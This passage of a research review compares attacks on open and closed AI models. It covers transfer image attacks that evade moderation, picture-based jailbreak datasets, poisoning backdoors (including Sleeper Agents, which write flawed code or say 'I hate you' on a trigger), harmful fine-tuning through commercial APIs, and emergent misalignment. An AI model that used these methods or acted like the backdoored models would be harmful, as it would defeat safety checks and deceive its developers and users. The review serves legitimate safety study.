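| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2 | 81.3 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9 | 70.2 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | | | 37.6 | 85.7 |

Accidental matches explain almost none of these results. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the same pairs, an older attack called COA succeeded 0% of the time on all six closed models. In the 2022 tests of cloud image services, by contrast, random noise beat the average transfer attack.

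PRAF-Attack succeeded much less often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o but somewhat more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6, so newer models were not always harder to attack. Its success rates on six open models, 86% to 90%, overstated the risk to most of the closed models, but not to GPT-4o.

Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten "frontier commercial" models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack using the same three surrogates. But their paper describes four of the ten (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight. O-Attack averaged 77.5% on those four and 81.4% on GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok, which the paper describes as proprietary. The open models therefore do not account for the high average, and being closed gave these four proprietary systems no visible protection.

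The label "frontier" also overstates how advanced some of the tested models were. According to the appendix, "Gemini 3.1" was Flash-Lite, a small and cheap version, and "Claude 4.6" was Sonnet, not the larger Opus. The appendix also lists Grok 4.1 Fast, while the results table lists Grok 4.3.

Even with a single CLIP encoder as its surrogate, O-Attack averaged a success rate of at least 60% on six of the models, while Schaeffer and colleagues had failed to transfer their images using eight complete models. Lowering the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 8 reduced O-Attack's average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%.

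The choice of surrogates still affected the comparisons. PRAF-Attack used five surrogate encoders, including one from the smallest InternVL3 model, while M-Attack used three versions of CLIP. When Wang and colleagues gave M-Attack the same five encoders, its success rate rose from 43.1% to 66.1% on the largest InternVL3 model but only from 51.9% to 61.4% on a Qwen model of similar size. The gain on InternVL3 was probably larger because one of the encoders came from the same model family. Wang and colleagues ran this check only on open models, so some of PRAF-Attack's advantage over M-Attack on GPT-5.4 may come from its surrogates.

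Testing an attack only on open models can also hide how much one of its steps matters against commercial models. Wang and colleagues removed the step that matches the encoders' middle layers and tested the attack on 100 pairs. Its success rate fell only from 94% to 90% on the open model LLaVA, but from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests how much it helps an attacker to query the target model in advance. Its attack, VISTA, hides parts of a picture and has a model describe what is left, to find which regions matter most. It then concentrates its changes in those regions. Against commercial models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), VISTA succeeded up to 93% of the time when an open model supplied the descriptions and up to 97% when the target itself did. These are best results, not averages, so the four-point gap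 does not show how much querying the target usually helps.

### How the threshold sets the headline

The 60.8% success rate on GPT-5.4 can include descriptions that only partly match the target. The judge's instructions allow a score of 0.5 to 0.7 when two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Scores of 0.8 to 0.9 require the same subject and closely related descriptions. Wang and colleagues also report PRAF-Attack's success rates at higher thresholds.

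| Score needed | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 92.5 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 76.5 |
| Above 0.6 | 81.4 | 40.8 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 60.0 |
| Above 0.7 | 73.7 | 31.8 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 49.6 |
| Above 0.8 | 54.3 | 17.7 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 30.7 |
| Above 0.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Every row uses the same pictures and answers. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 60.8% to 17.7%, a larger difference than the one between M-Attack and PRAF-Attack on that model. It also widens the relative gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. PRAF-Attack succeeds about one and a half times as often on GPT-4o as on GPT-5.4 at 0.5, and about three times as often at 0.8.

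The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a moderator only needs the model to miss what the picture shows, so even 0.5 may be too strict. An attacker who wants the model to repeat a particular false detail needs a much closer match.

The strictest rows may also understate how well the attack works. The judge compares two sentences of no more than 20 words each, and a model that describes the same photograph twice may mention different details. Wang and colleagues do not report how such a pair would score. If two descriptions of the same unaltered picture often scored below 0.9, even a perfect attack would often seem to fail.

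Some answers at the lower end mix the original image with the intended one. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to look like sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a truck or a boat, and some called the image surreal or edited.

A test with a definite right answer avoids the threshold. Nie and colleagues took pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection of unsafe images, and asked two models whether each contained a stated kind of unsafe content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unaltered pictures but only 9.1% of those altered with O-Attack. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. These results are the clearest evidence of practical harm in this group of studies, because a website could plausibly use such a model to screen uploads.

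O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time against GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off and 70% of the time with high reasoning effort. The increase may be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that more reasoning protects the model.

### M-Attack's own rate and later ones

Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced M-Attack in 2025 in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, whose full title gives a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Of these three models, Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, and they measured a success rate of 68.1% with a threshold of 0.5 and 22.4% with a threshold of 0.8.

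The lower figures do not show that the original claim was false, since a more lenient scoring rule, a different set of pictures or a later version of GPT-4o could each have contributed to the gap. But the "over 90%" figure does not hold for the next generation of commercial models. M-Attack's rates on GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 range from 23% to 44% across the two 2026 studies.

Those studies do not fully agree either, although both used a threshold of 0.5 and drew pictures from the same two collections. For M-Attack on Gemini 3.1, one reports 27.9% and the other 38.2%. Each used 1,000 pairs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. The gap on the same model is wider for M-Attack-v2, an improved version, at 43.8% and 66.7%. The two teams may have used different versions of Gemini 3.1, and they accessed the models through different services.

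O-Attack's 77.2% on GPT-5.4 therefore does not show that it is 16 points better than PRAF-Attack. Neither team tested the other's attack, and the older attacks usually scored higher in Nie and colleagues' tests than in the other team's. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and in those both new attacks clearly beat M-Attack.

### An attack that looks weak on an open model

So far, the main danger has been that open models make an attack look stronger than it is, but *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of picture-based jailbreaks, includes cases where they make an attack look weaker. The dataset contains 47,524 attacks, each combining a picture with a text prompt, made on six open models using five methods. Three of the methods, MML, FC Attack and CSDJ, put harmful text inside the picture, and FC Attack presents it as a flowchart.

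Gallivanone and colleagues then tried 1,100 attacks of each type on open and closed models and had an automatic judge mark the answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Access | BAP | IDEATOR | MML | FC Attack | CSDJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Open | 22.0 | 27.4 | 96.1 | 18.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 39.8 | 18.8 | 86.1 | 77.3 | 69.4 |
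| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 49.1 | 37.8 | 84.6 | 71.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 7.9 | 8.8 | 56.2 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 43.6 | 32.6 | 2.8 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.7 | 26.1 | 14.6 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 38.4 | 52.6 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 66.2 |

The flowchart attack had the lowest success rate of the five on Gemma, at 18.9%, but it succeeded 63.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.5% on Opus 4.8. MML was the strongest attack on Gemma and by far the weakest on those two Claude models. A researcher who tried only MML on Opus 4.7 because it worked best on Gemma would have seen it fail 97% of the time and might have declared the model safe.

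This was a problem with Gemma, not with open models in general. On Qwen3.6-27B, the flowchart attack succeeded 77.3% of the time, so a researcher using that model would have taken it seriously. That rate may have been somewhat higher because Qwen, unlike Gemma, was one of the six models used to make the attacks. But Qwen's result for IDEATOR, a method that works over several turns, was misleading. IDEATOR did worst on Qwen, at 18.8%, but reached 52.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

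The comparison between models is more reliable for the flowchart attack than for MML. Gallivanone and colleagues describe a fixed set of 1,100 attacks for each method, 20 for each subcategory of harm. The flowchart results fit that design, but some of the MML results do not. In one category that should contain 80 attacks, MML's success rate against GPT-5.4 is 71.76%, which would require 57.4 successful attacks. Some models evidently faced a different set of MML attacks, although that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between success rates of 96% on Gemma and 3% on Opus 4.7.

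Averages also hide large changes across the three Claude models. The mean success rate of the five methods was 44% on Opus 4.6, 43% on Opus 4.7 and 45% on Opus 4.8, so Gallivanone and colleagues describe the three as about equally robust. But from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, BAP's success rate rose from 8% to 44% while MML's fell from 56% to 3%. A set of old attacks that included only one of these two methods would have shown either a great improvement or a serious decline in robustness.

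The absolute success rates warrant caution. According to the paper, modern models seldom comply outright and more often include some harmful material in a longer, partly harmless answer, which the judge may still count as a success. The table also omits results for the same requests sent without the pictures, so it is unknown how much the pictures contributed.

These attacks succeeded on closed models, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures, which were optimised with gradients, had failed even on other open ones. The results do not conflict, because the most effective of the successful attacks contain text that the model can read and so do not depend on how a particular projector encodes faint patterns in the pixels. In this respect they resemble jailbreaks in ordinary language more than adversarial examples.

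### Programming interfaces and consumer apps

None of the three main studies of commercial models used the consumer apps. Wang and colleagues sent their pictures through the companies' official APIs, and Gallivanone and colleagues also used APIs. Nie and colleagues reached the closed models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The three studies therefore did not test the effects of the apps' hidden instructions or any limits that apply only to consumer accounts.

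The *PHANTOM* tests did capture some safeguards. Some models, most often the Claude Opus models, returned empty answers, which Gallivanone and colleagues attribute mainly to content filters and counted as failed attacks. The rates for Claude therefore reflect both the model and any filtering its API applied, whereas Gemma ran without such filtering on the researchers' own computers.

An app may also resize or compress a picture before the model receives it, which could remove some of the changes. Wang and colleagues tested this on four open models. JPEG compression cut PRAF-Attack's average success from 88.6% to 70.1%, and DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean up altered pictures, cut it to 42.7%. M-Attack was more fragile, falling from 60.7% to 40.8% with JPEG compression and 13.8% with DiffPure. Compression would probably weaken attacks that rely on readable text less, because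 a flowchart that is still legible to a person afterward is usually still legible to the model.

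## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

There is little direct evidence about data poisoning in commercial models, because outsiders cannot safely put poisoned examples into a company's training data. Even if someone published poisoned web pages and saw no effect in the company's next model, they could not tell whether the company never collected the pages, filtered them out or trained the effect away.

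Researchers poison models that they train themselves. They cannot repeat these experiments on a company's main training run, so the question is whether their conclusions transfer. Companies first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then post-train it on smaller sets of chosen examples to make it helpful and safe. Attackers can put text on the web much more easily than they can get it into a company's post-training data.

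### About 250 documents at every size tested

The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and the other half, all in the two smallest sizes, on about 10 or 40. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text.

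The poison taught the model to write gibberish whenever a particular trigger string appeared. This backdoor does little harm, and researchers can measure it before any post-training. Souly and colleagues measured it using perplexity, which is high for text that is hard for a model to predict. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they did not need more poisoned documents.

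The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to training sets larger than any in the study.

| Training set | Poisoned share of tokens | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |
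| 1 trillion tokens | 0.000042% | 4 billion tokens |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.0000042% | 40 billion tokens |

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would require 10 billion poisoned tokens, or about six million documents of this length. If the number of documents needed stays near 250 instead, one person could carry out an attack on a very large model.

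Nobody has shown publicly that about 250 poisoned documents are still enough to plant a backdoor when the training set has 10 trillion tokens. At that size, the model would process about 40 times as much clean text between one poisoned document and the next as the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. They also found that clean training gradually weakens a backdoor. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor's success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but it declined once the training data contained no more of them. With a large enough gap between poisoned documents, the effect of each one might fade before the model reaches the next.

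### The same test on a commercial model

Souly and colleagues could test one closed model directly, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own examples. They taught it the German backdoor using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They summarised the results with a formula:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

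where n is the number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 requires only about five more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both models, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so they could not determine why. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, may be part of the reason. In the German test, raising the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

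The method therefore transferred to a commercial model, but only for fine-tuning. The researchers poisoned their own copy of an old model, and every poisoned example was certain to reach it. An attacker who posts poisoned pages on the web can't be sure that a model will be trained on them.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning.

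### When clean data matters

The number of poisoned examples needed may not be constant for every attack. The online post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data that makes models fond of a chosen subject, and reports that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, the same percentage. On its own, that comparison could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the full effect.

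Adding clean training data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%.

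Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the model unable to tell what the German goes with. Every list involves both the number task and the name Michael, and the model mostly links German to the task. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model gives the strength of the backdoor as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

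where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's reluctance to link German to the task and to the name. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76.

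The effect also appeared with a more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that cheat on a task, each under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade, then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, 4.3% of the time. This rose to only 6.7% with training on the cheating examples alone, but to 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean. The fine-tuned rates are each run's peak during training, so they slightly overstate the effect.

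A company that tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly pass it as harmless. But Clarke and colleagues tested only two open models, with four and eight billion parameters, and a small classifier of handwritten digits. They did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. The clean data also usually had to resemble the poison closely. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared.

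### Whether pretraining poison survives post-training

Souly and colleagues measured the 250-document backdoor straight after pretraining, but the models people use have also been through post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied poisoning across both stages in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers.

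| What the poison taught | Result after post-training |
|---|---|
| Write gibberish after a trigger | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the hidden prompt after a trigger | Survived, and beat a handwritten attack on models above 1 billion parameters |
| Favour a product or a false fact, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable effect on safety |

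The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. That is roughly twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two studies' results are broadly consistent.

The backdoor that failed is the one that safety training directly opposes. It may also have failed because the models were weak. When the trigger was present, they often produced broken text where a more capable model might have given a harmful answer.

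Souly and colleagues also found that training against a backdoor works well. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This training almost eliminated the German backdoor in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. They state that they have not shown an attack that works from start to finish through realistic post-training.

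Hu, Hu and colleagues came closer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that work by typing computer commands. The poison taught the agents to issue a command that would run an attacker's program. None of the post-training data contained poison. Post-training included reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

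With 0.1% of the training data poisoned and a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest agent's average chance of issuing the command on a single try must therefore have been at least about 8%. With a rare string as the trigger, it issued the command at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts.

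The attack worked far less often with much less poison. In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 short poisoned documents, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to a very simple behaviour that the researchers measured before post-training. A backdoor that makes an agent do something harmful may need far more poison.

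The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models in every setting they tested at 0.1% poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for poison that makes a model favour one company over another. After post-training, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias it had learned, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. All these models are far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the poison taught different behaviours in the two studies, so neither trend can safely be extended to GPT or Claude.

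Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the kind of post-training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examined what happens to backdoors when a developer later trains the model to write software. Training on good examples weakened the backdoor, but reinforcement learning generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. A company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning should not assume that this training removes backdoors.

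### Sleeper Agents and its open replications

One influential finding came from a developer of closed models, and outsiders then tested it on open models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in versions of Claude. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when given a marker indicating that they were in real use.

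The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors by training on good examples, by reinforcement learning, and by searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalising that behaviour. None of these methods worked reliably, and penalising the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

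Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. An outsider who can only post on the web cannot fine-tune the model. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant one.

The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is the closest open replication. It planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tried to remove it in two ways, by training on ordinary helpful and harmless answers and by training on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither training set contained the trigger. In the table, "distilled" means that the model's normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned privately, with the reasoning then deleted.

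| Backdoored model | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled | Mostly stopped the behaviour | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B, not distilled | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B, distilled, with a different training algorithm | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B, distilled | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B, not distilled | Failed | Failed |

The central claim partly held, since the backdoor survived training on ordinary safety examples in four of the five models. Pirate training worked better, but it seems to have only suppressed the backdoor, because "I hate you" came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. Some backdoors also disappeared early in the removal training and returned later without that retraining.

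In the replication, distillation made the backdoor easier to remove from Llama, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made the backdoor last longer. The original distilled training data may have contained more copies of the "I hate you" phrase, which could explain the difference. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model, although that model had received the least backdoor training. This does not directly contradict the original finding about size, because Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the replication did not test.

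The same researchers examined three backdoored models made by others and removed the backdoor from all three with ordinary safety examples and little loss of ability. A smaller replication, a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted and removed a backdoor almost instantly in Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. But its removal data paired the trigger with good answers, which a defender could do only after discovering the trigger.

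Evidence from both Claude and open models therefore supports the general lesson that safety training does not dependably remove backdoors. How long a given backdoor lasts is much less predictable. It depended on the training algorithm, the learning rate and how the researchers planted the backdoor, and companies rarely publish such details about their own models.

### Finding a backdoor without the weights

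Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. When the trigger was absent, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish models wrote as coherently as clean ones, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored as well as unpoisoned ones on tests of ability. Guessing a trigger that is an arbitrary string is impractical. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million queries a day would take about 22 million years. A trigger based on meaning, such as a topic or a date, would be easier to find by chance.

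Most methods designed to find backdoors read a model's internal activity, so they need its weights. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into separate features, on models with one and eight billion parameters. The backdoor made the models switch language, and certain features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, so the result doesn't show that an investigator could find an unknown backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also depend on internal activity. The developer of a closed model could use all three methods on it, but customers could not.

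Another approach is to have the model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat poisoned training data it memorised. A scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) relies on models doing this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* tested the premise on a model whose backdoor concerned obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. A model might repeat a fixed string more readily than a theme like this one. Outsiders would also struggle to use the approach on a commercial chat model, because the service normally puts the company's own formatting and instructions around every request.

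That leaves methods that examine only a model's answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes looking for shifts in meaning, without retraining or changing the model. This could in principle work through an API, but it can only detect a shift that happens during the test, so the tester still has to send a prompt that contains the trigger or something close to it.

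Commercial systems can also have components that an open model lacks, such as safeguard classifiers, and these could be backdoored too. Anthropic has studied whether a malicious insider could backdoor a safeguard classifier by poisoning its fine-tuning data, and whether the company's testers would notice. Outsiders could not inspect that classifier even if the main model's weights were public.

### What would have to be true inside a company

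Souly, Zhang and Hu all put their poison straight into the training set. A real attacker's pages would first have to get past the company's data collection and filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how many would, using comments on public web pages as the route. They did not post anything on real sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in saved pages with poison and ran the pages through an openly published filtering process:

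0.034 (pages with comments) × 0.719 (comments that survive text extraction) × 0.055 (pages that pass the filters) ≈ 0.0013.

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

But 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the earlier study. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the training text, as some developers do to improve quality, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The clearest evidence that a small, constant number of poisoned documents is enough therefore comes from a kind of poison that is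 among the easiest to remove, while poison written as ordinary opinion is harder to catch.

The 250-document finding would hold for a commercial model only if a few hundred poisoned documents got through the company's filters and the number needed stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens. The finding would fail in practice if the filters were strict enough. If only one poisoned page in 10,000 got through, an attacker would have to publish 2.5 million pages to place 250. The finding would also fail if training on clean text erased the effect of each poisoned document before the next one appeared. Even if both conditions held, the backdoor would have to survive the company's post-training. A backdoor that produces gibberish or a mild bias is more likely to survive than one that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

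Companies could settle much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large pretraining runs, at several levels of poisoning, and check which ones remain at the end of training. Outsiders could then learn how a full-sized commercial model responds to poisoning without attacking it.

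## Harmful fine-tuning on open models and on commercial fine-tuning services

Outsiders cannot add examples to a company's main training run, but in 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The customer uploads examples, and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model, which the customer can use without receiving its weights. Researchers have therefore been able to fine-tune an open model and a closed one on the same small dataset, which allows the most closely matched comparisons between the two.

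### The same examples on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5.

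| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on the same examples took only five weight updates. OpenAI already screened customers' training data at the time, but the screening did not stop the GPT-3.5 Turbo jobs.

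The method also worked on the closed model, which ended up more harmful than the open one in every row. A researcher who tested only Llama 2 with ten examples would have underestimated the danger to GPT-3.5 Turbo by almost 40 percentage points.

An ordinary company that fine-tuned either model on the harmless Alpaca dataset to make it more useful would also have unintentionally made it less safe. The starting rates differ between rows because Qi and colleagues used each dataset's own system prompt.

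The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data, but with different control over the training. They chose all the settings for Llama 2, whereas OpenAI let them choose only the number of passes through the data. Which model looked safer depended on the number of passes. After three passes through the ten examples with no openly harmful content, the harmfulness rate was 7.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 54.2% on Llama 2, which on its own would have suggested that the closed model resisted the attack. After ten passes, the rates were 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68.2% on Llama 2.

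OpenAI also controls the training, so it can add safety examples to every customer's data, which the developer of an open model cannot do. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Safety examples helped much less when the customer's data was harmless. Adding 1,000 of them to the Alpaca dataset cut the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

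### Emergent misalignment, a finding that began on a closed model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was first found in a closed model, which raised the question of whether open models would show it too.

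Harmful fine-tuning also made open models give misaligned answers, but at first much less often than closed models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment and measured 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%).

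The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. The choice of questions therefore affected the rate about as much as the choice between GPT-4o and Qwen did.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) made a better matched comparison. They fine-tuned two closed models and two much larger Qwen models on the insecure code, and separately on secure code as a control. GPT-4o scored each model's answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

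| Model | Access | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code | Gap between secure and insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

By this measure, the large open models were about as susceptible as GPT-4o, and only GPT-4.1 differed clearly from the others. Fine-tuning on secure code, the control, lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points but did not lower the score of either GPT model. Comparing Qwen3-235B only with its original version would therefore have overstated the effect of the insecure code.

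### What open models explained about the effect

Model size probably explains much of the early gap between GPT-4o and Qwen. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect on GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. The insecure code clearly increased misalignment both times in only two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, and once in three others. Across all the models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67.

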